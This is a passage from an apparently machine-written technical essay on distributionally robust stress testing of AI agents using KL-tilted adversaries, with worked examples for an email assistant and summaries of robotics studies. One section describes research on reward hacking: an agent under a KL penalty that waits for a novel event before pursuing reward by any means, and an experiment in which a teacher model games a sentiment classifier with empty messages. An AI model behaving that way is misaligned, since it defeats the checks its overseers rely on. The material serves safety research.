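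Learned generators, such as the traffic model in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, may make the reference distribution P more realistic. Language models can do the same for emails and requests, but P then depends on the prompt. Asking a model to imitate "a busy manager" gives a different distribution from asking it to imitate "a confused new employee", so whoever designs the test has to decide how often each appears.

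For an office assistant, the logs are a sensible starting point, with a catalogue to cover new tools and new kinds of user. Attackers need a separate reference distribution, since their emails don't resemble ordinary ones.

### Scenarios with zero probability

The Gibbs tilt only multiplies the probabilities in P, so a scenario with zero probability under P still has zero probability at every temperature, however large its loss. The test results will not show that such a failure is missing.

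Scenarios with a tiny probability under P will almost never be tested either. When the loss runs from 0 to 1, the tilt at τ = 0.2 multiplies a scenario's probability by at most exp(5), or about 148. This raises a one-in-a-billion scenario to at most about one in seven million, so a test of realistic size will almost certainly miss it. This matters for language models, which in principle give every possible text some probability. Many people run them with a setting that discards the least likely next words, which turns very small probabilities into exact zeros. A tester who uses a language model as P should switch that setting off.

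The problem also grows as agents improve. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* observes that sampling from a fixed reference becomes inefficient because a better driver's remaining failures occur in scenarios to which the original traffic model assigns negligible probability.

### Mixing in a broader distribution

An obvious remedy is to blend P with a small share ε of some broader distribution B:

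P′ = (1 − ε) · P + ε · B

B might vary the size of the inbox over several orders of magnitude, or make tools fail in random combinations. If 1% of Yue's trial had been spread over inboxes of every size, the adversary could have found the failure that deleted 200 of her emails.

The change barely affects ordinary scenarios. Any test distribution within δ nats of P is within δ + log(1/(1 − ε)) nats of P′, and the added term is about 0.01 nats when ε is 1%. The adversary can also reach every scenario in B, because a distribution that draws only from B is at most log(1/ε) nats from P′, or 4.6 nats for the same ε.

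The drawback is that a penalty of 4.6 nats does little to restrain the adversary. In the example of the office assistant with four classes of scenario, we can mix in 1% of a broad distribution in which the assistant fails completely half the time and otherwise does as well as on routine requests. At τ = 0.2, that 1% grows to 25% of the test, and the soft worst-case loss rises from 0.166 to 0.221. At τ = 0.1, the share grows to 71%. If ε is 0.1%, the shares are 3% and 19%, respectively.

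The results depend heavily on ε, which nobody has measured. The broad component, B, helps testers discover failures but is a poor basis for estimating how much those failures matter. Testers can therefore label each scenario with the mixture component it came from and compute the headline loss from P alone. If a failure from B is realistic, testers should add it to P with a weight they can justify.

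### What a KL limit guarantees

Suppose an event, meaning any set of scenarios, has probability p under P and q under Q. However clever the adversary is,

q ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

This bound appears as a step in a proof by Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. They begin by sorting all scenarios into two groups, those in the event and those outside it. Grouping outcomes can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the grouped distributions is therefore at most the full one:

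q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

On the left, q · ln q + (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is at least −ln 2, and −(1 − q) · ln(1 − p) is at least 0. Therefore q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ KL(Q‖P), which rearranges into the bound.

In the four-class example, contrived scenarios have a probability of 0.1% under the reference distribution, and the tilt at τ = 0.2 has a divergence of 0.82 nats. The bound therefore caps their share of the test at (0.82 + 0.69)/6.91, or about 22%. The exact cap is 18.9%, which follows from Hur's proof that an event's most extreme probability within a KL budget comes from a tilt that treats the event itself as the loss. The actual share was only 6.5%, because the tilt wasn't chosen to maximise contrived scenarios and much of its divergence came from tool failures.

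The table gives the exact cap for some other events and divergences.

| Probability under P | Cap at 0.1 nats | Cap at 0.82 nats | Cap at 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 19% | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 7.9% | 26% |

The caps hold for any loss, so they protect a tester even if the scoring is wrong. But they are weaker than "KL-constrained" might suggest. An event 10,000 times rarer has a cap only about four to seven times lower in the first two columns, and three times lower in the last. In a test of 200 scenarios at 0.82 nats, up to 16 on average could come from a class that occurs once in a million sessions.

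The divergence is an average over the whole test, so a test with a modest divergence can consist mostly of ordinary sessions and include a few bizarre ones. A low probability does not show that a particular scenario is bizarre either, because any specific inbox, down to the last email, is extremely unlikely. The cap is useful only for classes of scenario that the tester has defined in advance, such as "every tool gives a false confirmation". The tester needs a separate check of whether individual scenarios look real.

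### When the reference is a learned imitation

If P is a model of reality, the KL penalty measures how far the adversary departs from that model. This can differ enormously from how far it departs from reality, which is what the tester cares about.

Generators and language models usually learn by maximising the probability of their training data, which amounts to minimising KL(reality‖model). This penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to things that happen, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things that never happen. Putting 0.1% of the probability on impossible scenarios adds only 0.001 nats to this divergence, but if a test distribution includes any of those scenarios, KL(test‖reality) is infinite.

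Suppose the contrived class in the four-class example is an error of this kind, with a true probability of zero. At τ = 0.1, it makes up 48% of the test and raises the soft worst-case loss from 0.318 to 0.383. The score therefore combines the generator's mistakes with the agent's, without separating them.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about agents. In language-model training, the reference policy is usually a base model that imitates people, and developers hope that the KL penalty will keep the agent from doing anything people wouldn't do. The paper's opening proposition is the point about the two divergences. The agent and the people can both be very close to the base model even when the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

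The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages over all computer programs consistent with its data, giving shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts the pursuit of reward by any means. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two programs, so the longer one keeps a fixed fraction of the shorter one's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then behave as the longer program predicts. If that program has weight w in the average, the switch adds at most log(1/w) to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the new behaviour continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

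Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, in which the agent played a teacher and a copy of the base model played the student. A separate classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which an empty message was the obvious continuation and added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

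A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when its original probability is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent or more frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token, which shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

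The opening proposition applies unchanged to test adversaries as well as agents, because it holds regardless of what the distributions are over. The mechanism in the experiment should also carry over when a language model plays the user over many turns. An adversary could incur a KL penalty once to start a strange pattern, such as sending the same request fifty times, and then let the model continue it with little additional penalty.

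The theorem transfers less well to test adversaries. Its bound grows with the length of the shortest program for the objective, and that program is short for an agent that adds up rewards. A test adversary's objective is the loss of one particular agent, and a program that maximises it may need to contain a description of that agent, which for a language model means billions of numbers. The bound could then be too large to be useful. The theorem also concerns behaviour that unfolds over time, so it has little bearing on a catalogue of complete scenarios. Cohen and colleagues say that, even for agents, their experiments support parts of the argument but do not validate the theorem, because real models are much weaker than the ideal one.

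An adversary that exploits a flaw in P produces a false alarm, which a person can read and discard. This is also milder than the harm an agent may do by exploiting a flaw in its base model. The more serious risk for a tester is that false alarms crowd real failures out of the test. Simple, repetitive scenarios that would disrupt almost any agent deserve the most suspicion.

Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator as a remedy. It keeps every model that still fits the data reasonably well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true distribution is among those models, the divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the truth, so limiting the first also limits the second. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

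Nobody yet knows how to compute this exactly for a large model. A tester could train several generators and take the lowest probability any of them gives each scenario, but Cohen and colleagues are wary of such ensembles where the stakes are catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. This method also narrows the support, because a scenario drops out of the test if even one generator gives it zero probability. Mixing in a broader distribution widens the support, so a tester who mainly fears missing a failure should prefer the mixture and accept false alarms.

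### Wasserstein distance

KL divergence ignores how similar scenarios are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate this with the greyscale histograms of three photographs: the true image, a low-contrast copy that the observer has, and a version too dark to make out. Measured from the copy, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL budget large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one.

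Their alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between scenarios. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. By this measure, the true image is 30.7 from the copy and the dark image is 84.0 from it, which ranks them correctly.

A Wasserstein adversary isn't bound by the support rule. As *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any scenario at a finite distance. With a budget θ, the adversary can move at most θ/D of the probability to scenarios at distance D or more from every scenario in the support of P.

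Suppose every trial inbox holds about 100 messages, and the distance between two inboxes is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of their sizes. An inbox of 10,000 messages is then two units away, so a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary assign up to 5% of the test distribution to such inboxes, even though they have zero probability under P.

That works because inbox size has a natural scale, but most of what an office assistant deals with does not. For example, "Delete the drafts" and "don't delete the drafts" differ by one word, while two requests with the same meaning may share no words. A tester can measure the distance between requests with a model that turns text into vectors, but the test inherits that model's errors. The tester also has to decide how many seconds of tool delay are equivalent to a tenfold larger inbox.

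Closeness to a recorded scenario does not guarantee realism either. An email with three garbled characters is very close to a real one, even if nobody would send it. The search is also harder, because a Wasserstein adversary has to look around each recorded scenario for a nearby one that is worse, running the agent each time, while a KL adversary only needs the agent's loss on scenarios drawn from P.

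Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine the two. Their adversary reweights the scenarios at a cost such as KL and then moves them at a cost c(x, x′). When both costs have the same price τ, the solution is again a Gibbs tilt, with the loss of each scenario replaced by

max over x′ of ( L(x′) − τ · c(x, x′) )

This is the loss of the worst neighbour minus τ times the transport cost of reaching it. If a logged session has a loss of 0.05, and a version with a huge inbox has a loss of 1.00 and a transport cost of 2, then at τ = 0.2 the session is given a loss of 1.00 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.60. The combined adversary can leave the support, and it can also shift weight between scenarios that are far apart, which transport alone would penalise heavily. Birrell and Ebrahimi used it to train image classifiers and improved accuracy under a standard set of attacks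 by about two percentage points on two datasets. This is weak evidence about emails, because images have an accepted measure of distance and emails don't. For an office assistant, the combination looks most useful for the few features that have a clear scale, with KL for the rest.

### Other divergences

KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, each of which averages a convex function of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) over P. The support rule applies if that function grows faster than linearly, because any Q that gives probability to scenarios outside P's support then has infinite divergence from P. Kuhn and colleagues list KL and Pearson's chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the ratio and one, among the divergences for which the rule applies. It doesn't apply for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event.

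Reversing the arguments, to KL(P‖Q), also lets the adversary use scenarios that have zero probability under the reference distribution. Gao and Kleywegt object that a fixed amount of probability can then go to any set of scenarios, no matter how extreme. With a budget of 0.1 nats, that amount is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. However, Kuhn and colleagues describe results showing that, in large samples, the reversed form gives the least conservative bounds on an expected loss estimated from data. It therefore suits a tester who wants to allow for having too few logs better than one who wants hard but plausible scenarios.

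The choice of divergence also affects which scenarios the adversary chooses most often. Nakanishi and colleagues work with a general f-divergence and try two cases. With KL, their adversary is the usual Gibbs tilt. With an alpha-divergence, which belongs to a one-parameter family of f-divergences, a small α produces a spike on the worst case and a flat distribution elsewhere. They approximate this by choosing the worst case with a fixed probability and drawing from P otherwise.

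The table shows four adversaries for the office assistant, each set to reach the same expected loss of 0.329.

| Divergence | Routine | Ambiguous | Tool failure | Contrived | KL from P in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 50.4% | 15.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 0.82 |
| Pearson's chi-squared | 32.5% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 1.9% | 1.02 |
| Total variation | 64.1% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 26.0% | 1.23 |
| Alpha-divergence, small α (approximation) | 65.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 26.9% | 1.28 |

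The total-variation adversary moves probability from the most harmless scenarios to only the worst. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents, where only reward-maximising actions gain probability even if the base model is perfect. The alpha-divergence adversary behaves almost like the total-variation one. Both adversaries produce tests that are mostly routine with a large block of contrived scenarios, so a developer would learn little about tool failures from them.

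Training against the spike worked about as well as training against the tilt. Nakanishi and colleagues trained robots on four simulated tasks and recorded each robot's lowest average score across a range of attacks. The tilt (KL) scored higher on two tasks (4,981 against 3,442 for a two-legged walker, and 2,757 against 1,487 for a four-legged "ant"), and the spike (alpha-divergence) scored higher on the other two. But their P covers only small distortions of sensor readings, so even the worst case is a small distortion. With emails or traffic, the worst case in the support may be absurd, and a spike on it is much harder to justify.

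Pearson's divergence deserves more attention from testers who don't trust the tail of their reference. Its weights rise linearly with the loss, whereas the KL tilt's rise exponentially, so a spurious class with a very high loss gains less weight. In the table, contrived scenarios have less than a third of the share they have under KL. However, the resulting test is easier to distinguish from ordinary use, at 1.02 nats instead of 0.82.

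## Choosing the loss and the temperature

The temperature must scale with the loss, because the tilt depends only on the ratio L/τ. In the four-class example, doubling every loss while keeping τ at 0.2 raises the share of contrived scenarios in the test from 6.5% to 48%, just as halving τ would. Adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change the test, because only differences in loss between scenarios affect the tilt.

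### Comparing harms

At τ = 0.2, an extra 0.1 of loss multiplies a scenario's weight by 1.65, and an extra 0.5 multiplies it by 12. The tester therefore has to decide how harms compare, such as how many misdirected emails are as bad as one wiped mailbox. Small changes in these scores can change a tilted test a lot, so a scoring scale that is good enough for a benchmark average may be too rough for it. Suppose the tester raises the loss for tool failures from 0.70 to 0.80. The average loss under P rises by about 2%, from 0.083 to 0.085. In the tilted test at τ = 0.2, tool failures grow from 27.5% to 38.4% of the scenarios, and the soft worst-case loss rises by a fifth, from 0.166 to 0.199.

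Session length causes a similar problem. If the loss is a total over the session, a session ten times as long can collect ten times the loss, and the adversary will favour long sessions just because they are long. Dividing by the number of steps fixes that, but then one disaster in a long session barely raises the average. A tester who is mainly worried about disasters can instead score each session by its worst action.

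### The agent's own randomness

A language model can handle the same scenario well on one attempt and badly on the next, so the loss L(x) in the Gibbs formula should be the average over the agent's attempts at scenario x. Running each scenario once and tilting by the result lets the adversary control the randomness in the agent's behaviour as well as the scenario.

Two scenarios can have the same average loss of 0.1 but different distributions of outcomes. In the first, the assistant always loses 0.1. In the second, it loses 1 on a tenth of its attempts and nothing on the rest. At τ = 0.2, tilting by the average loss gives both scenarios a weighting factor of 1.65. Tilting by single outcomes gives the second scenario a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(5), or 15.7. Within that scenario, 94% of the sessions in the tilted test are then failures, although the real assistant fails only 10% of the time,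 so the expected loss no longer describes the assistant that would be deployed.

Some methods give the adversary this control on purpose. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) lets an adversary reweight the agent's own choices of action, so that a learning agent is cautious while its estimates of those actions are still unreliable. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) instead averages before tilting. It scores each simulator by the robot's expected performance, averaged over a batch of starting situations, and the tilt uses only that score. Averaging first is usually right for stress-testing a finished agent, because the aim is to find which situations are dangerous.

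The average needs enough attempts because noise in the estimate inflates the weights. An overestimate raises the exponential more than an equal underestimate lowers it. For the scenario with a 10% failure rate, averaging over five attempts overstates the weight by 34% in expectation, and averaging over twenty overstates it by 6%.

Averaging also changes how a pass/fail loss behaves. The rule that all failures keep their relative frequencies assumes that each scenario always produces the same result. When the loss is a failure rate, the adversary adds the most weight to scenarios where the agent fails every time. At τ = 0.2, such a scenario gets 90 times the weight of an equally common one with a 10% failure rate.

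### Losses with heavy tails

When the loss has a heavy tail, such as a power law, the soft worst-case loss is infinite at every temperature, and replacing the KL penalty with a KL budget does not help. Suppose the chance that the assistant deletes more than t messages without permission is 1/t², so the average is about 2. The adversary replaces a small share ε of the ordinary distribution with sessions that have more than t such deletions. The resulting KL divergence is at most ε · log(t²), which grows very slowly with t, while the added loss grows almost in proportion to t. The table shows what the adversary can do with a budget of only 0.1 nats.

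| Messages lost, more than | Probability under P | Share of the test the adversary can afford | Added to the expected loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.54% | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.36% | 3,600 |

The last column has no upper limit. A test distribution that is very hard to distinguish from ordinary use can have an arbitrarily large expected loss, all of it from events that almost nobody will see.

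Real mailboxes are finite, and a finite list of recorded sessions always gives a finite soft worst-case loss. Faury and colleagues rely on this, since their sample is finite and their loss is bounded. But the result can then depend mostly on the length of the list. With N recorded sessions, the soft worst-case loss is at least the largest recorded loss minus τ · log N. In the mailbox example, the largest loss is typically about 100 among 10,000 sessions and about 1,000 among a million. At τ = 10, the soft worst-case loss is therefore at least about 8 for the smaller sample and about 860 for the larger one. From this increase, the tester learns only that the larger sample contains a worse accident.

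The simplest remedy is to cap the loss, for instance by giving any deletion of 100 or more messages the maximum loss of 1. Kim and Sreenath use Pinsker's inequality to show that an adversary can move the average loss by at most the range of the loss times √(KL/2). For a loss between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 nats can therefore raise the expected loss by at most 0.22. The drawback is that deleting 100 messages and deleting 10,000 then get the same loss. Using the natural logarithm of the number of deleted messages as the loss keeps them distinct, but the soft worst-case loss in this example is then finite only for τ above 0.5.

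### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers often use a program or another language model to score the agent's sessions. These judges make errors, and the tilt gives more weight to sessions they wrongly score as severe failures.

Suppose the judge in the four-class example misreads one routine session in 200. It treats a deletion the user requested as unrequested, and records a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.05. These misread sessions are 0.45% of ordinary use. At τ = 0.2 their weight is 0.0045 · exp(5) = 0.668 out of a new total of 2.954, so they make up 22.6% of the test.

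| Temperature τ | Share of the test that is false alarms | Soft worst-case loss, perfect judge | Soft worst-case loss, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (Q = P) | 0.45% | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.091 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 0.383 | 0.498 |

A judge that is 99.5% accurate on routine sessions is good enough for an average-case test, but at τ = 0.1 the test mostly measures the judge's errors. To keep such false alarms to 1% of the test at τ = 0.2, the judge could misread only about one routine session in 6,000.

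The fix depends on whether the errors repeat. If the judge misreads sessions at random, so that a second reading of the same session would usually be correct, averaging many readings spreads the error evenly over all routine sessions. Their loss then rises from 0.05 to about 0.055, and the soft worst-case loss at τ = 0.2 is 0.168, almost the true value. If the judge misreads the same wording every time, more readings by the same judge don't help. A person has to read the highest-scoring sessions and correct their scores before the tester recomputes the tilt.

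A failure that the judge mistakenly scores as harmless gets no extra weight, so a person who reads only the tilted test is unlikely to find it.

### Setting a KL budget

Once the loss is settled, the most direct way to choose τ is to fix a KL budget and solve for the temperature at which the divergence equals that budget. The divergence rises steadily as τ falls, so the tester can find this temperature by bisection. The tester picks one temperature that is too high and another that is too low, tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. Kim and Sreenath use bisection inside their training loop.

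For a budget of 1 nat in the four-class example, τ should lie between 0.2, which gives 0.82 nats, and 0.1, which gives 4.26. Bisection gives 1.96 nats at τ = 0.15, 1.25 at 0.175 and 1.01 at 0.1875, so the answer is about 0.19, where the expected loss is 0.365. If the tester has already measured the losses on a fixed catalogue of scenarios, the search needs no further runs of the agent.

A tester who only needs the worst expected loss can use an approximate temperature. The formula τδ + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)] reaches its minimum at the right temperature, so any other τ gives a figure that is too high, but only slightly so near the minimum. With τ = 0.2 instead of 0.188, the bound is 0.366 instead of 0.365. With τ = 0.25, it is 0.387. Kim and Sreenath prove the general version, in which the error in the value grows only with the square of the error in 1/τ. The mix of scenarios in the test is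 more sensitive to τ, so a tester who wants to run or read them should still solve for τ properly.

Faury and colleagues offer a shortcut:

τ ≈ √(variance of the loss under P / 2δ)

They recompute τ this way while training their decision rule. For a stress test, the shortcut is reliable only when the budget is tiny. In the four-class example, a budget of 0.01 nats gives τ = 0.80, but that temperature actually uses 0.015 nats. A budget of 1 nat gives τ = 0.08, which uses 5.3 nats, because the variance under P misses most of the long tail.

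The right size for the budget depends on its purpose. If it is there to allow for having too little data, it should shrink as the data grow. Faury and colleagues reduce theirs in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, which gives only a few thousandths of a nat for 1,000 sessions. Smirnova and colleagues similarly shrink the budget in each state as the agent visits that state more often. A stress test, however, is meant to cover changes in how people use the agent, and a longer log doesn't make those changes less likely. Its budget should reflect how much use could plausibly change, for example the divergence between last year's sessions and this year's.

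### Using detection error

Most people who will read a test result have little intuition for nats. A more intuitive scale is the chance that an informed observer could tell the test from ordinary use, which Hansen and Sargent proposed as a guide for economists. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a session is drawn from P or from Q, and the observer, who knows both distributions, sees that session. The observer does best by naming the distribution that makes the session more likely, and the success rate is one half plus half the total variation distance between P and Q.

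At τ = 0.2, the observer should guess "ordinary use" for routine requests and "stress test" for everything else. This rule is right for 90% of ordinary sessions and 49.6% of test sessions, or 70% overall. The observer improves quickly with more sessions. The last column of the table is for an observer who sees ten sessions from the same source and only counts how many are not routine.

| Temperature τ | KL in nats | Accuracy on one session | Accuracy on ten sessions, counting only |
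|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 52% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 4.26 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A tester can fix a target accuracy, such as 70% on one session, and search for the matching τ, just as with a KL budget. Pinsker's inequality links the two scales by limiting the accuracy on one session to ½ + ½√(KL/2). A budget of 0.1 nats therefore caps accuracy at about 61%, whatever the loss.

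The observer's accuracy on one session suits a claim about what a single user might meet, while a claim about what a whole week of use might look like needs accuracy on a batch, which requires a much higher temperature. Both measures only compare Q with P. If a language model wrote the scenarios in P, a person might spot every one of them as artificial, as might an agent that can recognise tests, and the detection error between P and Q would not show it.

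### Sweeping the temperature

Any single τ is partly arbitrary, so a tester can compute the results for many temperatures and publish the curve of expected loss against divergence, as researchers have done with simulated traffic. The curve matters most when the ranking of two agents changes with divergence, because a report at one temperature would not show the change. The four-class assistant does better in ordinary use than the one whose loss is always 0.17, but its expected loss reaches 0.17 at a divergence of 0.16 nats, and beyond that point the constant-loss assistant is better. A developer who expects use to stay close to the logs should choose the four-class assistant, and one who expects new kinds of users should probably choose the constant-loss assistant.

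A tester can also use the curve in reverse, by naming an unacceptable loss and reading off the divergence that produces it. The example assistant reaches an expected loss of 0.5 at about 1.8 nats. This approach avoids choosing τ, but somebody still has to decide what loss is unacceptable.

If a team publishes only one point on the curve, it should choose that point before seeing the results. With the four-class assistant, a team that chose τ afterwards could report a soft worst-case loss anywhere from 0.083 to 1.

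### Long episodes and repeated tests

So far each scenario has been a single choice by the adversary. Many agent tests unfold over time, with a simulated user who answers at every turn or a simulator that can fail at every step. The KL divergence for whole episodes is then the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the episodes the adversary produces, because the logarithm in KL turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

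A budget of 0.1 nats per turn therefore sounds strict but allows up to 5 nats over a conversation of 50 turns. Robotics researchers often discount each successive step by a factor γ, and Kim and Sreenath show that a per-step budget then limits the total to the budget divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.01 nats per step allows up to 1 nat over the episode. Cohen and colleagues advise watching the total divergence instead of the average per token for the same reason.

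A per-step budget and an episode budget allow different attacks even when their totals are equal. Suppose a search tool times out independently on 1% of steps in ordinary use, and a session has 50 steps. With 0.1 nats per step, the adversary can raise the chance of a time-out to 8% at every step. This gives about four time-outs per session instead of one every two sessions, but the adversary cannot make a time-out likely at any particular step. With 5 nats for the episode, it can use 4.6 of them to make the tool fail with certainty at one moment, just after the assistant has deleted the originals and before it has checked the copies. A per-step budget suits persistent problems, such as a flaky network or an impatient user. An episode budget suits badly timed accidents, and it is the natural choice when the tester draws whole scenarios from a catalogue.

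Divergence also adds up over independent sessions. At 0.82 nats per session, a batch of 200 sessions has a divergence of 164 nats, so the batch as a whole is easy to distinguish from ordinary use. This doesn't matter if the claim is about what one session could be like, but a claim about a bad month needs a budget that covers the whole month. If that budget is 1 nat for 30 independent sessions, each session gets 0.033 nats. In the four-class example, the matching temperature is about 0.58 and the expected loss is 0.117, compared with 0.365 when the budget is 1 nat per session.

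This arithmetic doesn't hold when failures share a cause. If a faulty software update has a 1% chance of happening, making it certain adds 4.6 nats to the divergence once, however many sessions it ruins. Kim and Sreenath separate these two kinds of change by splitting the total divergence into one part for the choice of simulator, which stays fixed for a whole episode, and another for what happens during the episode. They suggest dividing the budget between the two parts in a fixed proportion or adjusting the split during training. Separate budgets generally lead to different temperatures, whereas an adversary with one combined budget would do best using the same temperature for both parts.

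### Starting with a random adversary

The temperature can change while an agent trains against an adversary. A strong adversary at the start can prevent the agent from learning anything, and a weak one at the end leaves it fragile. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduced a method for this called Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL). The adversary begins by pushing the robot at random, at a very high temperature, and ends as a fully rational opponent, at a temperature close to zero.

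QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a probability distribution and, at each update, moves that distribution as far towards zero as two conditions allow. The robot's expected performance must stay above a set threshold, and the distribution must not change too much in one update. In one task, which used a hopping robot, the temperature fell while the robot performed above the threshold and stayed level or rose again when it didn't.

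The experiments covered 15 simulated control tasks. The researchers measured performance by freezing each trained robot and training a new adversary against it. They measured robustness by removing the adversary and changing properties such as mass and friction. The percentages compare each method with training without an adversary.

| Training method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Rational adversary throughout (Pinto and colleagues' method) | −5.7% | +10.1% |
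| Rational adversary, with noise added to the learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary whose strength grows on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary whose maximum force grows on QARL's schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The method in the fourth row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same automatic schedule but relaxes a limit on force instead of a temperature. It did worse on both measures. In these tasks, at least, limiting how cleverly the adversary chose its pushes worked much better than limiting how hard it could push.

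In a follow-up, *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) applied the idea to a simulated robot dog, the Unitree GO1. The adversary was an obstacle that moved sideways to block the robot. They then tested the robot in rooms that also held two fixed obstacles in random places. Over ten training runs, their method scored 0.39 for robustness, against 0.13 for training with a rational adversary throughout and 0 for training with fixed or randomly moving obstacles. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues print these figures with percent signs and don't define the measure, so the figures can be used to rank the methods but reveal little about how often the robot succeeds. They report that the robot can handle only one obstacle in front of it at a time.

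Neither study directly addresses which τ a stress test should use. Rewarding an adversary for randomness is equivalent to penalising its KL divergence from a uniform distribution over its actions, so the reference is random pushing, which may not be realistic. The temperature schedule also always ends near zero. A tester can still borrow the approach of starting at a high temperature and lowering it until the agent begins to fail, since the failures that appear first need the smallest departure from the reference.

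### A temperature for every state

A single temperature may also be wrong within one episode. With a fixed τ, the adversary barely changes the distribution when nearly all possible next outcomes are equally harmless, and changes it a great deal when they range from success to a crash. With a fixed divergence budget per step, τ has to vary instead. By Faury and colleagues' shortcut, a budget of 0.1 nats gives a τ of about 0.02 where the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 2.2 where the standard deviation is 1.

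In 2019, Smirnova and colleagues gave each state its own temperature by solving a small optimisation problem for each one, which is slow when a robot passes through millions of states. In April 2026, Kim and Sreenath trained a neural network to predict the temperature from the robot's current state and action, then corrected its prediction by bisection. Their method, RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimisation), also keeps a set of simulators with different masses, frictions and motor strengths, and tilts towards those where the robot currently does worst.

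An adversary should not take the worst of a handful of sampled outcomes. With 16 equally likely samples, that choice has a KL divergence of log 16, or 2.8 nats, at every step, which is far more than a sensible per-step budget.

The hardest test was a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the test, both limits doubled, to 0.5 kg and 1 m, as did the ranges of the random forces and torques.

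| Training method | Tracking error, familiar conditions (cm) | Tracking error, new conditions (cm) | Crashes, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Random variation of the simulator | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Training on the worst simulators only | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in familiar conditions and had by far the smallest error in new ones. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were, so the true gap is probably wider. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. If there were only 20, a method with no recorded crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to 14%.

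They also removed parts of the method in four simulated walking and running tasks. Robots did worse at extreme masses and frictions without the tilt across simulators, and they were also less robust without the learned temperature. Removing both gave the steepest decline. The version without the learned temperature used a direct search that stopped after a limited number of steps to save time, so its result does not show that a network finds better temperatures than a direct search.

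For tests of a finished agent on a catalogue of complete scenarios, a single bisection finds the temperature, so there is no need to learn it. Learning the temperature is worthwhile when the adversary acts at every step and there are too many states to solve for it separately in each one.

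## Drawing test scenarios from the tilted distribution

The Gibbs formula gives each scenario's probability in the test only up to the constant Z. With four classes of scenario, Z is quick to compute. With real emails, computing it would require running the assistant on every inbox that P allows, several times each if its behaviour varies. In practice, a tester can usually only draw scenarios from P and run the agent to measure its loss on them.

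Fortunately, Z cancels whenever the tester compares two scenarios:

Q\*(x)/Q\*(y) = (P(x)/P(y)) · exp((L(x) − L(y))/τ)

Sampling methods exploit this cancellation in different ways. They need very different numbers of agent runs, and they go wrong differently.

### Reweighting a batch

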